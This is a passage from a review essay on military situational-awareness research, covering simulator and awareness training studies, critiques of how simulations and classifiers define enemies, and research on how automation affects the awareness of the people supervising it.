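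The simulators also left out things that make awareness difficult. The pilots felt no g-forces, had no emergencies or bad weather, and faced no real consequences for running out of fuel. Their squadrons had competed for places, so they may have been keener than average. Schreiber and Bennett acknowledge most of this and say that later studies should test whether the skills transfer and how quickly they fade. They also ask readers to consider the lives and aircraft saved if the improvement "transferred completely to combat", but their study gives no reason to expect complete transfer.

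The evidence had long been thin. Wayne Waag, who worked on the F-15C awareness study, subtitled a 1991 conference paper on air combat simulation "Strong opinions but little evidence". In 1998 he and Herbert Bell reviewed the evaluations of combat flight simulators and set out the steps of a proper evaluation: ask the pilots, have experts rate them, measure their performance in the simulator, and finally measure it on a comparable task in the real world. Most Air Force and Navy evaluations supported simulators as a complement to aircraft, but they relied mainly on the opinions of experienced aviators. Very few transfer experiments had been done, and they covered only a limited set of combat tasks. The Mesa study greatly improved the evidence on performance in the simulator, but it did not measure performance on a comparable real-world task.

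Some of the improvement at Mesa probably transferred to real flight. The cockpits and software were nearly identical to the real ones, and flight simulators almost always help at least a little with the real task. Live exercises are a poor alternative because they are expensive, infrequent and restricted in airspace. Schreiber and Bennett estimate that a pilot of the previous generation might have needed a whole career to fly 40 engagements of this size. That much practice is unlikely to be useless in the air, but nobody knows whether it prevents 5% or 50% of losses.

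### Squads in a virtual village

Infantry work is harder to simulate than flying, because a pilot sits in a seat and looks at displays, while a soldier walks, crouches, listens and looks round corners. *Virtual Dismounted Soldier Simulation* (Knerr and Lampton, 2003) describes a system the US Army developed over four years. Each soldier stood in front of a screen about ten feet wide, with sensors tracking his head and rifle, and moved through a virtual town by pressing a thumb switch on the weapon. The computer controlled the enemies, the civilians and some of the squad.

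Three squads of six soldiers each spent two days on missions such as rescuing hostages, controlling a crowd and clearing a building. After every mission they reviewed a replay that could show the insides of buildings. All the leaders said they had become better at assessing the tactical situation. Observers, who knew which missions came first, rated the squads slightly higher on the later versions of comparable missions. But every squad's score fell sharply on its final mission, probably because the soldiers were tired.

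The soldiers' complaints are more informative than these ratings. They had particular trouble in the simulator with judging distance and locating enemy fire by sight or sound, both of which are basic to an infantryman's awareness. If the simulator doesn't provide the cues for these tasks, soldiers may learn to manage without them, which would prepare them poorly for fighting in real streets.

*Optimum Dismounted Soldier Training Experience* (Reitz and Richards, 2013) followed four squads at Fort Benning from training into live missions. Two squads were from the US Army, one was from the Marine Corps and one was from the Canadian Army. Three of them, with 34 soldiers, trained in headsets in a digital copy of the base's training village. The fourth, a US Army squad of nine, trained in the village itself. After three days of training for a mission, the squads carried it out live in the village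 against other troops. The missions were a reconnaissance, a cordon and search, and an attack, but each squad that trained in headsets missed one because of other commitments.

The soldiers rated their awareness after each mission using SART, a self-rating scale that critics say largely measures workload. The type of training made no statistically significant difference to their scores, which depended more on the mission and fell as missions became harder.

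The squads had also done a reconnaissance and an attack before training, so we can compare how their scores changed. On reconnaissance, the live-trained squad's average fell by 2.8 points, while those of the two virtual squads fell by 4.5 and 6.0. On the attack, the live-trained squad's average fell by 6.3 points, while one virtual squad's fell by 3.8 and the other's barely changed. Live training looks better on reconnaissance and worse on the attack, as one might expect if the differences were noise.

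Reitz and Richards conclude that the virtual systems affected awareness about as much as live training did. That would be impressive if true, because the live-trained squad had practised at the test site. But only one squad trained live, so the effect of live training can't be separated from the quality of that squad and its leader. A small experiment can also easily miss a real difference. The awareness scores were only self-ratings, and after each mission roughly one soldier in each group could not correctly say what the mission had been.

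The evidence on communication is also mixed. Reitz and Richards write in their abstract that communication increased significantly in the virtual squads compared with the live-trained one. But their detailed results show that soldiers passed more information to their leaders after either kind of training, with no significant difference between squads. Squad leaders asked more questions in the virtual village, and soldiers said they talked more there to make up for missing visual cues. The leaders' habit did not transfer when they returned to the real village, where they asked no more questions than the leader of the live-trained squad.

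### Teaching awareness directly

All four squads had already taken a five-day awareness course, so the experiment could not show whether that course worked. Other researchers have tested such courses separately.

SA Technologies, where Strater and Endsley worked, turned their recommendations for platoon leaders into two desktop programs. One taught time management and priorities, and the other taught patterns, communication and contingency planning. *Training Small Unit Leaders and Teams* (Evans, Knerr and Gesselman, 2009) describes a trial of the second program with 80 cadets at the Royal Norwegian Naval Academy. The cadets who used it had about two and a half hours of instruction.

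The cadets then went on a field exercise designed to exhaust them. Near the end, superiors ordered the squad leaders to attack a suspected special forces camp immediately. The camp was full of civilians, and the leaders should have recognised that it was a refugee camp. Two of the four leaders who had used the program refused to attack despite repeated pressure, while all four who had not used it attacked.

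The test is appealing because it measures what people did under stress, but it involved only eight leaders. If the training had no effect and two of the eight were going to refuse anyway, there would be a 21% chance that both were in the trained group. The result also depends on the courage to disobey as well as awareness, since a leader may have recognised the refugees but attacked because he had been told to.

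The Fort Benning squads took Advanced Situational Awareness Training, which contractors taught there in versions lasting four hours, five days and 22 days. The course teaches soldiers to spot an enemy hiding among civilians, mainly by reading posture, movement and other non-verbal behaviour. *Evaluation of the Advanced Situational Awareness Training Pilot Program* (Irvin, Bickley and Miller, 2017) gives the example of a man standing on a rise near a bend in the road, wearing clothes too bulky for the season, holding a small electronic device and watching a convoy closely.

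A soldier with all three levels of awareness notices this, concludes that the man may be an insurgent, and realises that he may set off a roadside bomb, or signal someone else to, when the convoy reaches the bend. Much of the course teaches soldiers what to notice, and there is some evidence to support this emphasis. Irvin and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which up to 76% of awareness errors began with a failure of perception. However, that analysis was of aviation, where cues such as warning lights are easier to interpret than a stranger's coat.

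Irvin and colleagues evaluated the course in three ways. Soldiers considered it some of the most relevant training they had received for Afghanistan, and they scored higher on written tests of the material afterwards. The third evaluation asked them to spot imminent threats in real police footage. This was the closest to the skill the army wanted, but its results were the least clear. Irvin and colleagues write that soldiers appeared to improve, "although not definitively so". The tests covered the skills the course taught rather than awareness in general.

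Test scores may rise because people take the test twice. Zimmerman, Leins and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Visual Threat Detection*, checked for this with a similar but much shorter form of training. Their computer program showed soldiers photographs of places where threats might be hidden. At first it marked and explained the important cues, and later the soldiers had to find the cues themselves within a time limit. They randomly assigned soldiers either to use the program or to do an unrelated task, and tested everyone before and after.

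The soldiers who used the program improved on the main measures, but so did those who had not, and the program made no detectable difference. Without the comparison group, the program would have looked like a success. The soldiers also said they found it valuable, which is a good reason to be wary of satisfaction surveys. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the tests resembled the program's exercises, so taking them gave the comparison group some of the same practice. Still, this was a fairer test than most awareness training has had, and its result is a reason to discount before-and-after gains elsewhere, including some of the improvement at Mesa.

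### Realism or instruction?

In *Fidelity Requirements for Army Aviation Training Devices*, Stewart, Johnson and Howse (2008) of the Army Research Institute reviewed the research on training transfer. They concluded that the method of instruction matters more than fidelity, which is how closely a simulator matches the real equipment and surroundings. Armed forces have generally tried to improve simulators by making them more realistic, which they argue is mostly the wrong priority.

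Their best example is a simulator for teaching B-52 pilots to refuel in the air. It had a detailed cockpit, a moving platform and excellent graphics for its time. At first every student flew either five or seven simulated sorties. How well students did in the simulator matched how well they did in the aircraft, so the training seemed to have added very little. The instructors then let each student continue until he could hold contact with the tanker for three minutes without an error. After this change, copilots training to become aircraft commanders needed 40% fewer real sorties to become proficient. The simulator was the same, so its realism can't explain the improvement.

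The Air Force's course for the Pave Low, a special operations helicopter, applied the same principle to a whole aircraft. Students mastered each task on the simplest device that could teach it, then combined the tasks in a full simulator. Some crews trained entirely in the aircraft because the simulators were out of service for maintenance, which created a natural experiment. Later, the crews who had used the simulators needed 20 flight hours to qualify for combat, compared with 50 to 60 for the others. Their new units rated them as better at almost everything except handling the aircraft, which the others had practiced more.

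This is some of the best evidence that simulator training transfers, because it comes from the units that received the crews. It is limited, though, because the crews were not randomly assigned, the ratings were retrospective, and the crews who trained only in the aircraft may have had a disrupted course. The crews' awareness was not measured either, but much of what they learned was mental work rather than handling, because the helicopter had complicated sensors and navigation equipment.

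A comparison at the Norwegian Police University College bears more directly on awareness. Some students used a simulator to practise whole incidents, while others used it only as a firing range. According to Science Norway, the first group reported higher awareness and better performance. Self-reports are weak evidence, but both groups used the simulator and differed in how they used it.

Some training does seem to need realism. Stewart and colleagues accept that pilots need accurate cues when they practise emergencies, because they have to diagnose the fault from what they see, hear and feel. Experienced pilots also seem to need more realism than beginners, who can be overwhelmed by detail before they know which parts matter. But expert preferences are a poor guide to what others need. Experienced pilots like simulators that move, and fly them better, but Stewart and colleagues found no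 evidence that the movement improves their performance in the aircraft. Evans and colleagues report that leaders using infantry training games saw more value in having an instructor present, and thought sophisticated graphics added nothing.

The B-52 case shows that bad instruction can waste a good simulator, but not that an instructor can make up for a poor one. To train awareness, a simulator has to reproduce the cues that people use to understand the real situation, and there is a limit to how far an instructor can compensate if those are missing. The simulator can be crude in other respects. Helicopter crews learning to fight as a company need realistic radios, data links and a detailed battlefield more than they need a perfect flight model. A soldier learning to locate a sniper needs realistic sound, because coaching won't help him if every shot seems to come from the same place.

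### One headset for training and combat

Mixed reality, which overlays computer images on the real world, could avoid part of this problem by letting soldiers train in real buildings against simulated enemies. The US Army's most ambitious attempt was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset that Microsoft developed from its HoloLens. Soldiers would wear the same device in training and in combat, where it would show them maps, the positions of friendly troops, and night-vision and thermal images.

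The headset did poorly in early tests. In a 2022 trial, most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain or nausea. The Pentagon's testing office found that soldiers hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly than with their existing equipment, and that units completed their missions more successfully without the headset. Soldiers also complained of limited peripheral vision and difficulty telling friend from foe, so the headset may have reduced their basic awareness of their surroundings, though it was meant to increase awareness. Microsoft later redesigned it, and these results apply only to the first version.

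In 2025 the defence company Anduril took over the programme from Microsoft. That September the Army awarded Anduril and another company, Rivet, contracts to prototype a successor called Soldier Borne Mission Command. The 2022 trial tested the headset as combat equipment and did not establish whether soldiers who train with it are more aware when they take it off.

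## What do simulations teach soldiers to see as an enemy?

The designers of a simulated village have to decide which of its inhabitants are enemies. Researchers who study situational awareness mostly take that decision for granted and score trainees on whether they notice the threat. In *Configuring the Other* (2016), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, argues that this approach misses part of what training does, because simulations also produce the categories by which someone comes to count as a threat.

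### FlatWorld

Her main case is FlatWorld, a project that ran from 2001 to 2007 at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies. The US Army had given the university $45 million over five years for the institute, which opened in 1999 and was supposed to bring Hollywood's skills to military training. The institute's director called the plan a "holodeck", after the room in Star Trek that can imitate any place.

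FlatWorld put trainees in a room instead of the headsets, often attached to cables, that earlier virtual reality systems used. Paramount Studios built the first walls and props in a warehouse in Marina del Rey, with help from a Star Trek production designer. Some of the walls were "digital flats", large screens named after the painted panels of a stage set. A visitor could open a real door and look out on a virtual street, while speakers in the floor imitated the sound and vibration of explosions.

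In 2012 Jarrell Pair, the project's former lead designer, gave Suchman more than 1,000 of its files, including a 2005 video in which he shows a visitor round. Before he opens the door, we hear a Muslim call to prayer and distant gunfire. He explains that he is demonstrating what the system can do, not telling a story. A drone flies past the doorway and reappears on another screen. He uses a tablet to bring in a very loud helicopter, as an example of how an instructor can raise the stress.

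Then someone knocks. Pair opens the door to a masked gunman, says "Whoops, it's a bad guy", and stands still while the gunman shouts in Arabic and opens fire. Pair uses the tablet to make him disappear. After another knock, an American soldier appears, whom Pair calls "our hero" and credits with the shooting. A car drives up and a man fires from it, so Pair leaves by the back door, where Humvees are waiting. A boy on a balcony shouts "Hey US, over here!" and throws a rock, which bounces audibly on the floor.

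Suchman finds three divisions in this scene. One is between real people in the room and virtual people, who can be shot without anyone getting hurt. Another is between Americans and others, mostly Iraqis or Afghans in these simulations. The third is between friends and enemies. In the demonstration, these divisions match so closely that being local is almost the same as being hostile. The visitor is real, sees the street from the American side, and escapes with American help. The local people are all virtual, and each of them ends up shooting or throwing something.

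In a 2013 talk, published as *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary* (2016), Suchman says that situational awareness presumes "recognition of that which is already there". She borrows her alternative from the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that people repeat norms about sex until bodies seem to fit them, rather than simply finding sex in nature and describing it. Suchman suggests that "the enemy" works in a similar way. Armed forces repeat the figure in training, films and operations, and soldiers learn what they are partly by learning whom they are against. Real people never quite fit the figure, which is why armed forces must constantly repeat it and why it can change.

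### The village in the tomato factory

FlatWorld was short of money until 2003, when the institute adapted it for Fort Sill in Oklahoma. Soldiers there rehearsed calling in artillery and bombs on targets they were observing. At a conference in November 2006, a contractor for the Office of Naval Research told the institute's staff that the Marines were interested too. A year later, Marines began training in the Infantry Immersion Trainer, a mock Iraqi town inside an abandoned tomato factory at Camp Pendleton, California.

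The Marines' mock town had streets about three people wide. The houses had real doors, tea sets and wall hangings, and machines pumped in smells. Role players of Middle Eastern descent worked alongside figures projected on the walls. Thermal cameras detected where the Marines' dummy bullets hit a screen. A projected figure fell at once if hit in the head, heart or spine, but otherwise might take several shots to fall.

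The projections interfered with situational awareness in the ordinary sense. Marines learn to move around a suspicious person to judge the threat, but a bomber projected on the wall behind a couch is a flat image that they can't see from another side. A Marine who moved around to look would see the edge of the couch against the wall.

Suchman also notes that the Marines in a public television film about the facility were training in an imitation of Iraq but, according to the end of the film, would deploy to Afghanistan later that year.

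### Who counts as a threat

The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants. US forces therefore speak of "positive identification" of a target and of whether it poses an "imminent threat". Both judgements depend on definitions as well as on what soldiers can see. A camera can show that a man is carrying a rifle, but whether he is a fighter depends on what else people in the area use rifles for and on what the rules count as fighting.

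Officials can also widen the definitions. *Imaginaries of omniscience* (Suchman, 2022) cites a 2012 New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence after their deaths explicitly proved them innocent. If a strike killed ten unidentified men of military age, this method would record ten dead combatants and no mistakes. A Justice Department memo similarly held that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

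An air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2009 shows how such a category can override doubt. Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel trucks, which got stuck on a sandbank, and a crowd gathered round them. Air support was available only if troops in contact with the enemy faced an imminent threat. The German commander, Colonel Georg Klein, declared such a threat, although no troops were at the scene. The pilots questioned this repeatedly, but the air controller insisted that intelligence showed everyone there was hostile. The bombs killed more than 100 people, most of whom were arguably civilians. The pilots' infrared images were poor and sharper ones might have helped, but the judgement that the crowd was hostile didn't come from the images.

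In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), Suchman distinguishes whether a weapon hits its chosen target from whether someone was right to choose that target. Officials often conflate the two when they call a weapon accurate. A missile that lands within a metre of its target is accurate in the first sense, even if the target was the wrong man.

She supports this with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures for US drone strikes in Pakistan. Of 3,341 people killed between 2004 and 2015, the Bureau identified 52 as high-value targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children. It classed the remaining 2,565, about 77%, as "other". These figures are a good reason to distrust claims of surgical precision, but they don't give an error rate, because the "other" category could include many low-ranking fighters as well as many civilians. The category mainly shows that outsiders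 could establish little about most of the dead.

### Seeing everything

*Imaginaries of omniscience* extends the argument to the US military's plans to link all its sensors and weapons in one network. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, said the aim was to ensure that "the commander's perceived reality equals actual reality". Suchman objects that this treats the situation as separate from the forces observing it, when those forces change what they observe. If soldiers break down the door of a neutral family, they may make the family hostile. A network could then correctly detect the hostility without detecting that the soldiers had caused it.

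She makes the same objection to Endsley's model of awareness. This is somewhat unfair, because Endsley accepts that expectations distort perception and that actions change the situation. They actually disagree about ground truth. Before anyone can score an answer to "where is the enemy?", somebody must have decided who the enemy is. A simulator's designers can decide this themselves, but there may be no settled answer in a town where loyalties shift from month to month, as they did around Kunduz.

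### How a classifier inherits its labels

Project Maven, which the Pentagon announced in 2017, is a concrete example of Suchman's point. It was to use software to detect objects in drone video. People prepared the first training data by hand, labelling 150,000 images with 38 categories.

A program of this kind, called a classifier, assigns a label to each training image, and the training procedure adjusts the program's settings to bring its labels closer to the labels people gave the same images. Engineers then test it on labelled images left out of the training. They often call the human labels "ground truth", although a label only records what somebody decided about an image.

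Suppose the labellers mark every pickup truck with several men in the back as a militant vehicle, and that of 100 such trucks, 60 carry militants and 40 carry farm workers. A classifier that reproduces the labellers' rule perfectly will score 100% when tested against their labels, but it will be wrong about 40 trucks. More images labelled in the same way won't help, because a large dataset tends to average out random mistakes but not an assumption that the labellers share.

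This matters much more for some labels than for others. People on opposite sides of a war could agree on what counts as a truck, but perhaps not on who counts as a militant. When Suchman wrote, the Pentagon had not published Maven's 38 categories, so outsiders couldn't tell how many required a judgement about allegiance. She quotes a press report that mentions an "ISIS pickup truck", a label that clearly requires one. She raises the same doubt in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”* about the AI systems that now recommend targets.

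Work makes the best case on the other side. He cites a study of almost 1,000 engagements in Afghanistan, in which misidentification caused half of the cases where forces hit a non-combatant or a restricted site. Humans made all of those errors, and he concludes that there is a moral duty to find out whether AI can do better. His argument is persuasive for errors such as mistaking a shovel for a rifle, since a machine may well tell the two apart better than a tired person. But it is much weaker when the error comes from the definition of a target, because a machine trained on the same definition would repeat the error faster.

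### What the archive can show

Suchman's evidence from FlatWorld is about designers and reveals little about how soldiers behave. She acknowledges that she worked from documents rather than observing the project, and that the files include nothing classified or proprietary. No trainee appears in the 2005 tour. Pair wanted to show off the equipment, and a gunman at the door serves that purpose better than a grocer would. The tour shows which figures the designers chose when they needed people to fill an Arab street, but not what anyone learned from them.

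To connect simulation with combat, Suchman describes an August 2008 raid on the Afghan village of Azizabad, which she says reads like a scenario from the Infantry Immersion Trainer at Camp Pendleton. The US commander first reported 30 to 35 dead men of military age and five dead women and children. The United Nations and the Afghan government counted 90 dead civilians, 75 of them women and children. But Suchman gives no evidence that the troops had trained at Camp Pendleton, or that training affected what they did.

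Jon Lindsay, whose work she also cites, provides better evidence that military routines can create their own enemies. He served with a special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province and found that its procedures for producing targets reinforced a narrow view of the area and the unit's existing preference for raids, and hindered its understanding of the people who mattered there. His account supports her general idea, though the problem he describes arose in the headquarters rather than the simulator.

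She argues that training teaches soldiers to associate danger with certain clothes, sounds and faces, a claim that experiments can test. She also makes the bolder claim that the enemy doesn't exist apart from the practices that define him. That seems wrong about a man who is about to set off a bomb, because he is dangerous whatever the Marines have learned to call him. It is more plausible about the many people whose status depends on a rule, such as a villager who sells food to both sides.

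### The trainers' case

The Marines who ran the trainer said it taught restraint. A newspaper report linked its opening to civilian deaths in Iraq in 2004 and 2005 that had embarrassed the Corps. The trainer's director, Tom Buscemi, said in the television film that the scenarios forced Marines to make "the proper moral, ethical and legal decisions". He also wanted a Marine's first firefight to be no worse than his last simulation, presumably because a Marine who has already experienced the noise and confusion will think more clearly.

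In the film, one Marine shoots a projected woman, and the operator says that instructors will discuss target identification with the unit afterwards. Another Marine, Private First Class Taylor Vena, admits to shooting a civilian who was standing too close to an insurgent, and is glad it happened on a screen. The trainer scored highest for teaching the rules of engagement and how to escalate force gradually, in an assessment by its design team. The assessment covered only the training, not what the Marines did in Iraq or Afghanistan.

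The institute had also built a scenario that doesn't fit the pattern of friend and enemy. In its Mission Rehearsal Exercise, set during the breakup of Yugoslavia, a lieutenant is on his way to help other troops when an army vehicle hits a civilian car and badly injures a boy. He must decide whether to split his force to get the boy to hospital, while the mother kneels beside her son and a television cameraman films. In this scenario, the army owes something to the local people. A small flaw was that the software couldn't show two bodies touching, so the mother couldn't hold her child.

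Whether such training teaches restraint depends heavily on who is in the scenario. Buscemi described the innocents as women and children, "mixed in with the insurgents". Suppose a scenario has ten armed men and ten unarmed women and children. A Marine can get every decision right either by shooting only the people with weapons or by shooting all the men, and the instructor can't tell from the score which rule he has learned. If the designers add ten unarmed men, a Marine using the second rule will shoot them too, and the instructor can correct him.

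The rule "shoot the men" is uncomfortably close to counting every man of military age as a combatant. The trainer included some peaceful men, since in the film a role player in traditional dress shakes a Marine's hand. We don't know how often Marines had their weapons raised when they met such men, which is when the lesson would matter.

### Experiments on the decision to shoot

Some mistaken shootings have little to do with categories. *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015) examined response inhibition, the ability to stop an action already begun. According to Duke Today's *Brain Training May Help Avoid Civilian Casualties* (2015), 88 young adults played a Nintendo Wii game in which they had to shoot armed figures and spare civilians. Players with more attention problems shot more civilians, while restless or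 fidgety players did not.

One group then spent three one-hour sessions on computer exercises in holding back a response, and another practised visual search. Afterwards the first group shot fewer civilians, while the second group's performance did not change. The first group also hit more of the right targets, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to fire.

*Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* (Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) reported improvement after cognitive training among police officers using live ammunition and their own service weapons. But *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?* (Harris, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) found no clear benefit in a preregistered randomised trial run with the UK's defence laboratory. Students searched pictures for an armed person over six sessions, either with or without a distracting image that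 they had to ignore. Those who practised ignoring it improved on a simple test of inhibition, though they had started from a lower level. They did no better than the others at deciding whether to shoot.

This evidence is inconclusive because only 49 of the 73 students finished, and they pressed keys at home under no stress. For shots at unarmed people, the most important result here, the data were about equally consistent with a difference between the groups and with no difference. Inhibition training may help somewhat, but it is probably less reliable than the first study suggests.

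How often people shoot someone unarmed varies a lot with the scenario. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* describes a close-combat assessment in which 24 people faced role players before training. Seven of them fired on an unarmed man. Six fired on one who behaved aggressively and two on one who was passive, including one person who fired on both. Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024), in *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, tested 52 German police cadets with video scenarios. Training in awareness and in where to look made the cadets faster, but it could not reduce mistaken shootings because none of them shot an unarmed person.

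The studies closest to Suchman's modest claim concern race. Sim, Correll and Sadler (2013), in *Understanding Police and Expert Performance*, had people decide quickly whether to shoot black and white figures who might be armed. Novices who had just read articles about black criminals showed a pronounced racial bias, while those who had read about white criminals showed none. The articles did not affect police officers or people who had practised the task. But practice did not remove the bias when the training linked black people with danger, for example by arming more of the black figures. Training in a village where all the men are insurgents raises much the same problem.

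Extra mental load can also undo the benefits of good practice. It "completely erased" them in an experiment with undergraduates described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021). Marines in a firefight are under much more load than those students were, so they may lose the benefits too.

There is also some evidence of bias against the people shown in FlatWorld's streets. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (2026) reports that participants, who included police and civilians, responded faster and made fewer errors when an armed figure was Arab than when he was white. Participants already had this association, which a simulator may strengthen or weaken.

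All these experiments make the decision simpler than it is in war, because the experimenters count everyone with a weapon as a legitimate target and no one else. A more direct test of Suchman's modest claim would train two groups of Marines in the same virtual village. For one group, nearly every man in local dress would be armed, while for the other, most would be shopkeepers, policemen and fathers. Both groups would then judge the same new scenes, including some in which an armed man is guarding his own house.

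## What does automation do to the awareness of the people who supervise it?

People who supervise a machine often understand the situation less well than people who do the job themselves, and they respond more slowly when the machine fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The evidence is fairly good for laboratory tasks but weaker for experts doing realistic work, where some studies have found no loss of awareness, or even a gain. Much of the effect seems to depend on what people do with the attention that automation frees.

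### Why monitoring is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about chemical plants and similar industries, points out that engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable. They still leave the operators any tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when something unusual happens. Operators then have to handle the hardest moments of the job without the routine work that used to prepare them.

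Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. They used this time to build up a set of predictions and decisions about the plant, which takes longer than reading the dials. Someone who has only been watching the plant has fewer of these to draw on, so if he has to act quickly, he must act on very little information.

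Supervisors also get out of practice at manual control. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, but after years of monitoring they may start to overshoot and have to correct themselves, as beginners do. They then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. And since people usually take over when something has already gone wrong, they have to do a harder job than usual with weakened skills.

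Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken, and people don't watch a system closely once it has worked well for a long time. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

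Her most awkward point is that when a computer makes decisions by weighing more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check in real time whether it has followed its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the engineers installed the computer because they thought human judgement was inadequate for the task, so it is unclear why the supervisor's judgement should prevail over the computer's.

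Bainbridge argued from experience of industrial plants and offered few measurements. The half-hour limit on attention may not apply to an air-defence crew during a raid, when they have plenty to look at. It seems more relevant to the quiet weeks beforehand.

People supervising automation also turn to other tasks when it doesn't seem to need them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tried Autopilot shortly before its first fatal accident in the United States in 2016. Although he knew far more about the system than most drivers, he became so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

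### The navigation experiment

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether automation reduces awareness even when people have the same information in front of them. Their participants made decisions in a simulated car-navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. The level of help ranged from none, to advice that the person could accept or reject, to full automation. Then the expert system failed and the participants had to decide for themselves.

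People who had been working with automation took longer to make decisions after it failed, and those with lower awareness tended to be slower. Their perception of the information (level 1) was intact, but they had lost some comprehension of what it meant for the task (level 2). This loss was smaller when people had kept more control over the decisions.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route can read the relevant facts without working out how they bear on the choice, as someone choosing the route must. This suggests that a better display of the facts would solve only part of the problem. The result comes from a simple task that people had only just learned, and choosing a route slowly is very different from losing track of an air battle.

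### From information to decisions

It therefore matters which part of the work the machine takes over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. In air defence, a machine might detect an aircraft on radar, classify it as hostile, recommend an attack and fire the missile. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. One battery might classify aircraft automatically but leave every decision to its crew, while another might also recommend which aircraft to attack first.

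The main evidence on how the stages affect people is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Its results have become known as the lumberjack effect, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. With more automation, meaning that the machine handles later stages or has more authority within a stage, performance should be better while the machine works and worse when it fails.

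The experiments measured different things, so the team ranked the conditions within each one and calculated how closely the rankings matched, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance while the machine was working (+0.51, from 16 experiments) and with worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34, from nine). It also went with lower awareness on average (−0.29, from 11), but the experiments disagreed. Five found lower awareness with more automation, four found no difference and two found higher awareness.

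Some of these awareness scores were also indirect. When people followed bad advice or missed something the machine had failed to flag, the team counted this as a sign of low awareness. This is a reasonable rough guide, but it assumes that low awareness caused the errors, which is part of what such research needs to show.

The team's most influential result comes from six experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that selects a decision. The second kind helped more in normal operation (+0.68) but did much more harm after a breakdown (−0.90). The team's explanation, similar to that of Endsley and Kiris, is that choosing an action forces people to think the situation through, and a machine that chooses for them removes the need.

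Only two of the six experiments measured what happened when people had to take over, and the same research group in Berlin ran both, so the figure of −0.90 is less conclusive than it looks. Automation that recommends a decision plausibly harms awareness more than automation that presents information, but how much more is still very uncertain.

### Experts and realistic work

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments in this research used participants other than students. Those four involved air traffic controllers, airline pilots and military personnel. Three of these experiments measured awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the theory may work for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours but explains little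 about complex jobs.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of a power plant. The crews followed emergency and test procedures by hand or with increasing help from a computerised procedure system. Their awareness rose as the system did more, and they coped no worse with failures.

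Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed, not the procedure system, and one would expect a working system to help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also object that the experiment tested operators on which readings were important at a given moment, rather than on what the readings were. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. There were only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, so the experiment could have missed a real negative effect. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop when the system did more.

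These are good objections, and the first leaves little support for the claim about failures. The finding on awareness holds up somewhat better, because knowing which readings matter is part of understanding a plant, and the automation did not seem to erode that knowledge. Wickens and colleagues conclude that whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex work is still an open question.

Even Endsley has found that automation can raise awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), people divided a fast-moving control task with a computer in various ways. They were more aware when the computer selected among the options, perhaps because this left them free to watch the rest of the task. But they recovered less well from failures when the computer also carried out the actions, so greater awareness evidently doesn't guarantee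 that people can take over.

Research on driving is also divided. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found many more glances away from the road with automation, while others did not. However, drivers who take up another task during automated driving are less aware than those driving by hand. This fits the idea that automation frees attention without determining where it goes. A crew may know more than before if it uses the spare attention to study the wider situation, but will know less if it answers messages instead.

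### Complacency, bias and overload

Suppose an air-defence operator approves an attack on an airliner that the software has wrongly classified as hostile. He may have skipped the radar data because the last few hundred classifications were correct. This is complacency, in which he trusts the machine and so checks it too rarely. Or he may have looked, seen that the aircraft was following a civilian route, and deferred to the software anyway, which is a clear case of automation bias. Or he may have wanted to look but had six other aircraft to deal with, which is overload.

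The terms overlap, because researchers also speak of automation bias when someone accepts an output without checking it. They usually divide its effects into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* gives an example from outside the armed forces. At the UK Post Office, the people in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the accounting system was wrong. The faulty system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

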